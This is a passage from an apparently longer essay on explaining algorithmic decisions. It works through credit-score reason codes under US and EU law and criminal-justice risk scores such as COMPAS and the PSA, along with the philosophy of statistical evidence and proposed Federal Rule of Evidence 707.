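To build a credit model, a lender collects what it knew about past borrowers when they applied and fits a formula that separates those who repaid from those who defaulted. In a traditional scorecard, an applicant earns points for each factor, and the total is the score. Lenders often scale the points so that a fixed number of them doubles the odds of repayment.

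Suppose a lender's pass mark is 200, people who score exactly 200 have odds of 20 to 1 of repaying, and every extra 20 points doubles the odds:

odds of repaying = 20 × 2^((score − 200) / 20)

An applicant called Nadia scores 175. Her odds of repaying are about 8.4 to 1, so her risk of default is about 11%, compared with 5% at the pass mark. The lender refuses her because it believes her risk is higher than it is willing to accept, even though by its own figures she would probably repay.

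| Factor | Nadia's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 45 | 50 | 75 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 45 | 42 |
| Use of credit cards | 40 | 60 | 63 |
| Past payments | 70 | 48 | 50 |
| **Total** | **175** | **203** | **230** |

### From the score to the printed reasons

An American lender must give Nadia its principal reasons, often called reason codes because lenders pick them from a standard list. To find them, the lender has to work out how much each factor contributed to her low score, which depends on whom it compares her with. In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary on the lending rules, *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable methods. The lender can look for the factors on which she fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those at or slightly above the pass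 mark.

By the first method, Nadia lost 25 points on time in her job, 20 on credit cards and 5 on income, and gained 22 on past payments. These attribution scores add up to the 28-point difference between her total and the comparison group's. A lender that prints two reasons would list "length of employment" and "use of credit cards". By the second method, she lost 30 points on income, 23 on credit cards and 22 on time in her job, so the lender would print "income" and "use of credit cards". The model is the same in both cases, and both notices list factors it scored.

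Nadia could miss out on a loan because of the choice of method. Suppose she receives the second notice and moves to a better-paid job, which earns her 30 more points for income but loses her all 20 points for time in her job. Her new score is 185, and the lender refuses her again.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) use a similar case to argue that a short list of factors can mislead people who act on it. Changing one fact about yourself often changes another, which the lender may have left off the list.

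They contrast principal reasons with counterfactual explanations, which describe a small change that would have reversed the decision. For example, Nadia might be told that she would have passed if she had paid off enough credit card debt to earn 25 more points. This is better advice, but it can hide what mattered most. Barocas and colleagues warn that if a lender mentions only what is easiest to change, an applicant may never learn that the decision depended largely on her race. Principal reasons are closer to a justification because they concern what counted most against her, whether or not she can change it.

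Even "a small change" needs a definition. One lender's data might make an extra year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's might make it $10,000, so the two lenders could give the same person different advice.

### Where the reasons and the grounds come apart

Nadia's scorecard is easy to explain because each factor adds its points separately. In many newer models, the effect of one factor depends on another. Suppose such a model predicts a 5% risk of default for people with low debts who have been in their jobs for years. A new job alone raises the risk to 7%, high debts alone raise it to 9%, and the two together raise it to 25%. The lender refuses anyone above 10%, so it refuses Omar, an applicant with both a new job and high debts.

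One common way to divide Omar's extra 20 percentage points between the two factors is the Shapley value, from game theory. It averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. If the new job is added first, it adds 2 points and the debts add 18. If the debts are added first, they add 4 points and the new job adds 16. The job's share is therefore (2 + 16) / 2 = 9 points, and the debts' share is (18 + 4) / 2 = 11.

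The lender's notice lists "level of debt" and "length of employment". Both reasons are accurate, but the application failed because of the combination. Omar would have got the loan if either fact had been different, but he can't learn that from the notice and may well think he has to change both.

He also may not know whether a factor was too high or too low. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Barocas and colleagues imagine a model that favours people who have been in their jobs for two to four years over those who have stayed for five or more. Someone with six years in a job who reads "length of employment" would naturally decide to stay longer, which wouldn't help.

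The gap can be even wider when a model's internal categories match no human concept. Suppose a model scores a loan applicant from two years of bank transactions, relying on a pattern in the timing and size of payments that nobody has named. A second program identifies salary deposits as the input that most affected the score, so the lender gives "income" as the reason for refusing the loan. The deposits did matter, but someone with the same income and a different pattern of payments might have been approved. "Income" may be a familiar word applied to a category people have no concept of, like "black dots" beside a picture of a mole.

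### American law at the end of 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending. Since Congress amended it in 1976, it has also required lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit or worsen an existing customer's terms, or to tell people how to get those reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender used, even if the applicant can't see why a factor is relevant. The regulation's commentary uses the age of an applicant's car as an example. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

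Regulators have changed how they describe this duty's application to AI. Goodwin's *CFPB Says Creditors Must Provide Reasons For Taking Adverse Action* (2022), a law firm article, describes a 2020 blog post in which a CFPB official wrote that the existing rules had "built-in flexibility". The bureau later added a disclaimer saying that the post's account of the rules was incomplete.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) made no exception for complex algorithms. A lender could not use an algorithm if its complexity prevented the lender from giving specific and accurate reasons, and failing to understand its own methods was no defence. Lenders could use a second program to explain an opaque model, but only if they could validate the explanations, which the bureau thought might be impossible for some models.

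A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), deals with lenders who choose the nearest reason on a standard form. It gives the example of an algorithm that turns someone down because of his profession. "Insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender thinks the profession matters because of what it pays. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, not just "purchasing history".

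The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. As America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* (2025) points out, such documents never had the force of law, and lenders still have to obey the Act and Regulation B. NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. A lender may now find it easier to argue that a rough description of an opaque model is good enough, but it would struggle to argue that it owes no reasons at all.

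The bureau has since weakened other parts of Regulation B. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a lawsuit that two organisations filed in October 2026 against three of the changes. None of the three removes the duty to give reasons, but one could make the reasons less useful by ending liability for lending policies that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. An applicant who learns from a notice that her lender used a factor of this kind would find it harder to challenge.

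Colorado is going the other way. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. If they refuse someone a loan or an account, they must show her all the data the AI used and give her a way to correct mistakes. *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the state has adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

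### European law at the end of 2026

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions that organisations make about people by purely automated means. It also entitles those people to meaningful information about the logic involved. For years it was unclear whether these rules covered credit agencies, which calculate scores but leave the lending decision to lenders.

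The EU's Court of Justice settled much of this in December 2023. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA described in general terms how it calculated scores but kept the weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank wouldn't know how the agency reached the score.

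The ruling depends on how heavily a bank relies on SCHUFA's score. A bank that relies on it heavily is like a listener who believes a speaker and refers any challenge back to her. The Court made sure that SCHUFA has to answer such challenges.

A second case concerned what the answer should contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an unfavourable automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that the contract would have cost only 10 euros a month and that the customer's credit score was good. She asked how the agency had assessed her.

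In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's explanation of an automated assessment must enable the person assessed to understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The agency has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, but it doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. A page of equations wouldn't be enough, since few people could use it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the agency says that the information contains trade secrets, it must show them to a court or regulator, which decides how much she can see. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts more work for regulators and more disputes about procedure.

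The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the systems themselves. It classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must meet standards, including for data quality, accuracy and human oversight. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in May. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the rules for this group of high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The Act separately gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision.

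### What the reasons are for

Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2021) gives the best-known philosophical defence of a right like this. She argues that people have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. This interest matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't choose to avoid. She concludes that people have a right to explanations because opaque decisions seriously threaten this interest, explanations are necessary to protect it, and, she thinks, the burden of providing them is tolerable.

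Credit fits this description fairly well, since few people can buy a house without a lender checking their records. Nadia needs to know what counted against her so that she can say "that missed payment wasn't mine" or pay off her credit card before she applies again. Vredenburgh would also have lenders explain what is supposed to justify their rules. American law doesn't require this, so a lender can tell an applicant that the age of her car counted against her without explaining why it should.

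This argument does not depend on whether the lender's belief is warranted, so reliabilists can accept it. If people who score 175 default about 11% of the time and the lender has good evidence of this, the lender is warranted in believing that Nadia's risk is about 11%, whatever it prints in the notice.

The way the duty works supports this reading. An American lender must give Nadia reasons if it refuses her a loan, but not if it approves one. Yet it needs warrant for believing that she is a good risk as much as for believing that she is a bad one. A lender can also satisfy the duty without having warrant. If it scored applicants by a factor unrelated to repayment and disclosed that factor in its notices, the notices would be accurate, but its beliefs about the applicants would still be unwarranted. European lawmakers also put the AI Act's accuracy requirements and its right to an explanation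 in separate provisions.

A lender can also have a justified belief about an applicant's risk without giving her reasons she can use. Nadia's lender had a reliable scorecard and sent her an accurate notice, but the notice led her to take a new job that couldn't get her the loan. The lender had obeyed the law, but on Vredenburgh's account it hadn't protected her interest in planning around the rules.

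Someone could still argue that reasons matter to warrant, because applicants know things that lenders don't. They are the people best placed to spot a lender's errors, and a lender that gives no reasons loses their help. Suppose that in 50 of every 1,000 refusals, the lender turned down a good applicant because of a mistake in her records. If notices stating the reasons prompt 30 of the 50 to get the mistake corrected, only 20 of these wrongful refusals remain.

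This matters more in lending than in medicine because lenders don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, which leaves a large gap in their track records. So the evidence reliabilists prefer is weakest for refusals, the decisions for which the law requires lenders to give reasons.

I think this is a good argument for giving reasons, but it doesn't make them a condition of warrant. The lender could fill the gap by approving a random sample of people below the pass mark. If it lent to 500 people who scored 175 and about 53 of them defaulted, it would have direct evidence that the 11% was right. It could also find mistakes in its records by showing applicants their data, as Colorado will require, without saying which entries mattered. Reasons would still help people with long records decide which entries to check first.

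Warrant does become an issue once an applicant objects. If Nadia replies that the missed payment belongs to another woman with the same name, and the lender ignores her, the lender is no more justified than Goldman's Jones, who ignored evidence against his memories. The case of a lender that keeps its reasons secret so that nobody can object is less clear. Goldman denied that a justified believer must always have gathered all the evidence he could. But a lender that arranges not to hear objections can't treat their absence as evidence that it is judging applicants well.

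Another argument for the opposing reading is that a lender without specific reasons knows only what people like Nadia tend to do and nothing about Nadia herself, like a court that holds a bus company liable merely because it runs most of the city's buses. But giving "length of employment" as a reason doesn't solve this problem, because it also relies on a generalisation about people who have recently changed jobs. And the lender's belief that her risk is about 11% is only a belief about probability, which statistics can support.

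If the duty doesn't come from the conditions for warrant, it needs a moral or political basis, and not everyone thinks it has one. *No right to an explanation* distinguishes several meanings of such a right, including a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained, and argues that in most cases no such right exists. Much depends on whether Vredenburgh is correct that the drawbacks of requiring explanations are tolerable. For example, a lender that replaces an opaque model with one it can explain might turn down 300 good borrowers whom the opaque model would have approved, though it could give them clear reasons.

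If Rudin is right that readable models are often just as accurate as opaque ones, a lender with a scorecard like Nadia's could explain its decisions with little harm to anyone. Requiring explanations could do much more harm when a lender reads every transaction in an applicant's bank account, particularly to people with no credit history, whom a traditional scorecard might reject because it has nothing to score.

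## Risk scores and machine evidence in criminal justice

Courts use scores similar to Nadia's to predict what people accused or convicted of crimes will do next. Like the lender, courts are missing some outcomes, because nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Courts also have rules about what sort of evidence can justify a decision, and some philosophers think purely statistical evidence isn't the right sort, however accurate it is.

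### What the scores predict

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a pretrial score used in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An arrested person gets points for facts such as age, previous convictions, pending charges and parole status. One total, from 0 to 73, is used to predict whether the person will miss a court date, and another, from 0 to 30, to predict a new arrest. The judge sees each total converted to a score from 1 to 6, along with a recommendation. A 6 for new arrests always leads to a recommendation to detain, which happens in about 16% of cases.

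This score is easy to understand because the judge's report lists every factor and judges have been trained in how the points work. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial score with nine factors, is just as easy to read. COMPAS, the program whose 130 or more inputs worried Rudin, is harder to examine because its owner keeps the formula secret. But its inputs are ordinary facts about people's lives and records, so it is opaque for commercial reasons, not because its categories are strange.

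The target is more of a problem. Judges want to know whether someone will commit another crime, but developers usually train and test these scores on arrests. Suppose courts release 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods, and 300 in each commit another crime. Police arrest 180 of the reoffenders in the first neighbourhood, which they patrol heavily, and 90 in the second. A score that gave people in the first neighbourhood an 18% risk and people in the second a 9% risk would match the arrest records perfectly. A judge who took it to measure reoffending would think the first group twice as dangerous as the second, when both have a 30% risk. Police also arrest people who have done nothing, which pushes the arrest figures up.

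Convictions are not an obvious improvement, since they add the courts' mistakes to those of the police. The labels behind Wu and Zhang's face classifier had this problem. Missed court dates are better in one respect, because the court records them itself. But the same entry covers a man who fled the state and one who couldn't get the morning off work, and a judge worried about flight cares mainly about the first.

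### What *State v. Loomis* allowed

In 2013 police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned them when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

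Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. He said that he couldn't check the accuracy of a score whose formula was secret, that the score described groups of offenders and not him, and that it took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments in 2016. It pointed out that he could check the facts about him that went into the score, and it accepted that including sex made the predictions more accurate. The judge had also said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

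The court did limit how judges may use the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider a score alongside other evidence when deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but it may not be the determining factor. They may also consider it when setting the terms of supervision. Any report containing the scores must warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had validated them on Wisconsin's population, that studies had raised concerns about their fairness to minority offenders, and that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing.

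A rule that a score may inform a decision without determining it is hard to enforce, since a judge may not know what she would have decided without the score. A reliabilist would also worry less about the formula's secrecy than about the lack of local validation. Wisconsin could have tested the scores on its own offenders without seeing the formula. Until it did, its judges were relying on a record from somewhere else, as were the hospitals that bought Epic's sepsis model.

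### COMPAS against untrained people and a two-feature formula

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a comparison of COMPAS with people recruited online. They gave 400 participants short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, including age, sex, current charge and criminal history. Each participant read about 50 defendants, predicted whether each one would reoffend within two years, and found out after each answer whether it was right.

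The average participant was right 62.1% of the time. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority prediction was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 65.2% for COMPAS on the same 1,000 defendants. Dressel and Farid also built a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions, and it was right 66.8% of the time. According to the records, about 45% of the defendants in the full data had reoffended, so always predicting that a defendant would not reoffend would have been right about 55% of the time.

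Among defendants with no new offence on record, participants wrongly predicted reoffending for 37% of Black defendants and 27% of White defendants, even though they didn't know the defendants' race. The corresponding figures for COMPAS were 40% and 25%. Black defendants in the data tended to have longer records, so anyone who relied on previous convictions would produce such a gap.

The comparison may overstate how well people predict. In 2020 Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that people did worse than algorithms when nobody told them after each guess whether they were right. Judges seldom get feedback that quickly. The result for the two-feature formula doesn't depend on feedback, though, and it supports Rudin's claim that a readable model can match a secret one. But reliabilists should say that a well-tested score from either model justifies at most a belief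 about how likely a new arrest is. Even a high score doesn't justify believing that a defendant will reoffend, since both models are wrong about a third of the time.

### A randomised trial of a pretrial score

Unlike Dressel and Farid's experiment, a randomised trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested what judges do with a score. *Man and machine* (2026) describes it as the first field trial of its kind. The judge received the PSA only in randomly selected cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, analysed the first 1,891 cases and found that the PSA had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

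In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai (2024) asked whether the PSA made decisions more accurate. They counted a decision to impose cash bail as a mistake if the defendant would have stayed out of trouble without it. Nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post bail would have done otherwise, but randomisation gets around this problem.

Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group. Without the score, the judge releases 700 people without cash bail, and 140 of them get into trouble, which leaves 560 good releases. With the score, she releases 720 and 145 get into trouble, leaving 575 good releases. Because the groups were formed at random, both should contain about the same number of people who would have behaved well if released. So 15 more good releases mean about 15 fewer people had to post bail needlessly. There were also 5 more bad releases,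 so the score prevented about 10 mistakes overall.

In the trial, the PSA did not improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. Replacing the judge with the PSA's recommendations would have made those decisions less accurate, and so would replacing her with the language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested, which is now old. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a newer randomised trial in Utah to look for ways to improve the PSA.

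### Judges who override the score

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang reached a less favorable conclusion about judges. In a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020, judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of all cases and more than half of those in which it recommended detention.

To evaluate these overrides fairly, the researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants. This required estimating how some detained defendants would have behaved if released. About 60 judges worked shifts in the court, and which judge a defendant got was close to random. The most lenient judges released nearly everyone with certain scores, so the researchers could use those cases to estimate how defendants with the same scores whom stricter judges detained would have behaved.

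On average, overriding the algorithm raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The pattern was similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only new violent crimes, so it doesn't depend entirely on arrests for minor offences.

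The Wisconsin trial and this study can both be right because they measure different things. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would get into trouble if released. A judge detains 10 people, including 4 of the 20, for a total of 22 mistakes: 6 needless detentions and 16 bad releases. An algorithm that also detained 10 might catch 6 of the 20 and make only 18 mistakes. But if its designers set it to detain 30 people, it might catch 12 and make 26 mistakes. Following its recommendations would then lead to more mistakes than the judge makes, even though it ranks people better than she does. Angelova and colleagues compared rankings, whereas the Wisconsin researchers tested the recommendations as they stood. The courts and judges may also have differed.

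The overrides bear on whether shared concepts help people to notice errors. These judges knew and understood all the algorithm's factors, which is much more than the clinicians with heat maps had, but most still overrode it badly. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, and in court records they detained more low-risk people after hearing about another defendant's violent crime. The best judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, none of which the algorithm used. This fits the argument that someone who combines a score with other evidence should know what the score leaves out, but all the judges had that knowledge and only a few used it well.

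How a court presents a score matters too. Albright studied bail in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when the state added explicit recommendations to a score that judges already received. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed judges' decisions even where the predictions stayed the same. In those cases, the recommendation gave the judge no new information about the defendant.

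### The prisoners and the gatecrasher

According to a well-known argument, a court shouldn't convict anyone on a score alone, even if the score were right 96% of the time.

Twenty-five prisoners are exercising in a yard. Twenty-four of them attack and kill a guard, while the other hides. A witness sees this from too far away to recognise anyone. If the state prosecutes one prisoner at random, there is a 96% chance he is guilty. Most people think a jury shouldn't convict him. Yet they might accept the word of an eyewitness who knew the man by sight, even if such witnesses are right less than 96% of the time. The legal scholar Charles Nesson introduced a case of this kind in 1979.

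The standard of proof is lower in civil cases, where a claim usually only has to be more likely than not. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid, and nobody issued tickets. The probability that any given spectator is a gatecrasher is 50.1%, so the organisers could apparently sue all 1,000 and win every case, including those against the 499 who paid.

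In 1986 Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that these cases lack individualised evidence, which is evidence with the right sort of causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says she saw this prisoner strike the guard, his striking the guard probably caused her testimony. But nothing he did explains why the figure of 24 out of 25 counts against him in particular. Thomson thought a jury that convicted him on that figure would be right only by luck.

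In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher gave a different account, based on sensitivity. A person's belief is sensitive if they would most probably not have held it had it been false. The jury's belief in the prisoner's guilt is insensitive because the statistics would have been the same even if he had been the one who hid. The eyewitness's identification is sensitive because she would probably not have named him if he had hidden.

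But Enoch and his co-authors think courts should value sensitivity for its effect on incentives, not for its own sake. If two systems of evidence were otherwise alike and one convicted fewer innocent people, it would be odd to choose the other because its verdicts were more like knowledge. Their concern about incentives is that a prisoner who sees the others attack, and who knows that courts convict on statistics, can expect the same treatment whether he joins in or hides, so the law gives him no reason to hide.

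These cases are awkward for a simple reliabilist. A jury that believed each of the 25 prisoners guilty would be right 96% of the time, but many philosophers would say it is justified in believing only that each is very probably guilty. A reliabilist could require higher reliability, but we can always imagine a larger yard, such as one with 1,000 prisoners where only one hid. A reliabilist could also accept that the belief is justified and say that convicting a person requires more than justified belief, as performing surgery may.

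### Is an opaque score bare statistical evidence?

The hospital's model raised false alarms for 150 of 5,000 healthy patients, or 3%. So if this patient had been healthy, the model would most probably have returned "no cancer". Its verdict depends on something in his own lungs, as both Thomson and the sensitivity account require. The model therefore differs from the figure of 24 out of 25, even though nobody can name its categories.

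Dressel and Farid's formula is much more like the prisoners' case, although anyone can understand it. Loomis's age and previous convictions, and therefore his score, would have been the same even if he was going to stay out of trouble. A future crime also can't cause a present score. Thomson's condition might be met if something such as an impulsive temperament caused both a long record and a later crime. But we can't tell from the number of convictions alone whether a man's record came from his temperament or from heavy policing where he lives.

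So whether a score is bare statistical evidence has little to do with whether people share the concepts behind it. Replacing COMPAS with a readable formula would let Loomis check the arithmetic, but it would still describe what happened to other people with similar records. A judge who relies on her experience of young men with long records is also using statistics, but less carefully.

Familiar concepts can help a court find out whether evidence is sensitive. Suppose a face recognition program matches a suspect to a video from a car park. If the program was responding to his face, it probably would not have matched him to a video of someone else. If it was responding to the car park, because it had learned from an earlier photograph of him there, it might have matched him whoever was in the video. Knowing what the program was responding to would reveal this problem, but so would testing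 it on videos of other people in the same car park.

A sensitive match can also be weak evidence. Imagine that police search a database of 10 million faces that includes the culprit. The program always matches the right person and wrongly matches one innocent person in a million. The search will produce about 11 matches, only one of them correct, so each match has about a 9% chance of being the culprit. The culprit's match is sensitive, since the program would almost certainly not have matched him if he had been elsewhere. But the court can't tell him apart from the other ten without more evidence. It therefore needs to know at least the program's error rate and how police used the program.

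The argument from incentives gives shared concepts a larger role. If a prison sentence depends on a secret score, or on an unnamed pattern in a person's records, someone who wants a short sentence may not know how to get one. This argument resembles Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation. It gives courts a good reason to use scores that people can follow, but it doesn't make predictions from other scores any less warranted.

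Bail and sentencing may also call for different standards from a verdict. A bail judge has to make a prediction, so she can't demand evidence caused by a crime that hasn't happened yet. Extra years in prison are harder to defend with a prediction, because the offender is then being punished partly for what similar people did. The limits in *Loomis* leave room for using a score to predict risk, but try to prevent its use to lengthen a sentence.

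### Proposed Rule 707

At trial, a prosecutor may want to use a machine's output as evidence of what happened. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already covers experts, including those who rely on AI. Whoever calls an expert must establish that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) explained in its May report that it is unclear whether this test applies when a witness merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition program and has no idea how it works.

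In August 2025 the judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would extend Rule 702's four requirements for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The evidence would have to meet those requirements if the same conclusion from a human witness would have to meet them. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments on the proposal.

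Supporters argued that a party shouldn't be able to avoid the test for experts by replacing the expert with a program. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule because AI outputs often function like expert testimony (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

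Others thought the rule premature. One statement in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) called the problem improbable because anyone who offered such technical evidence without an expert would be taking a big risk. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad, and the American Association for Justice, a group of trial lawyers, said the same of the rule, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warned that the rule would probably encourage unreliable evidence, presumably by giving parties an official way to offer it without an expert.

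A Florida lawyer objected in *Public Comment Proposed Rule 707* (2026) that AI outputs are not testimony and express no human opinion. Sparrow and Flenady would agree, but this doesn't settle whether the rule is good, because courts can require evidence that an instrument is reliable, just as they can for a speaker.

The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. The new draft refers to "artificial intelligence" and would require advance notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but a judge could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Some commenters had wanted an expert every time, while others had been content with unbiased validation tests.

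Under the draft's explanatory note, when nobody can explain a system's result, a court should usually find that the party offering it hasn't shown that the method is reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the machine was trained and by showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. The committee thus treats the lack of an explanation as a reason to doubt reliability, but it allows a good enough track record to remove that doubt, even if nobody shares the machine's concepts.

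The note also tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the relevant population and whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case. The hospital's doctor should ask the same questions about range. Judges should also consider whether the opposing side has learned enough about how and why the system works. This is partly a matter of fairness, because a defendant cannot cross-examine a program as they could an expert.

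Rule 707 remains a draft at the end of 2026. The advisory committee did not send the new draft out for comment, but planned to consult technical experts in the autumn and consider whether any rule was necessary. Its supervising committee took no action in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026) reports that the advisory committee met in Boston in October and opened with a panel on deepfakes, a separate problem. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

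As an alternative, the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI and use the existing framework to decide which of them to admit. Solum (2026) recommends this proposal in *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*. No rule squarely stops a police officer from telling a jury that ChatGPT had concluded the defendant was guilty. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would usually keep it out, because the jury can't question the neighbour. The advisory committee thinks the present rule probably doesn't apply to AI statements, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI. Bellin's proposal would treat a chatbot as a speaker for this one purpose, without anyone having to decide whether it really asserts anything.

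Neither proposal would do much about risk scores. The Federal Rules of Evidence, apart from those on privilege, don't apply to bail hearings or sentencing, and most of the courts that use these scores are state courts with their own rules. Even if Rule 707 took effect, a federal judge could consider at sentencing a score that she would have to exclude at trial.
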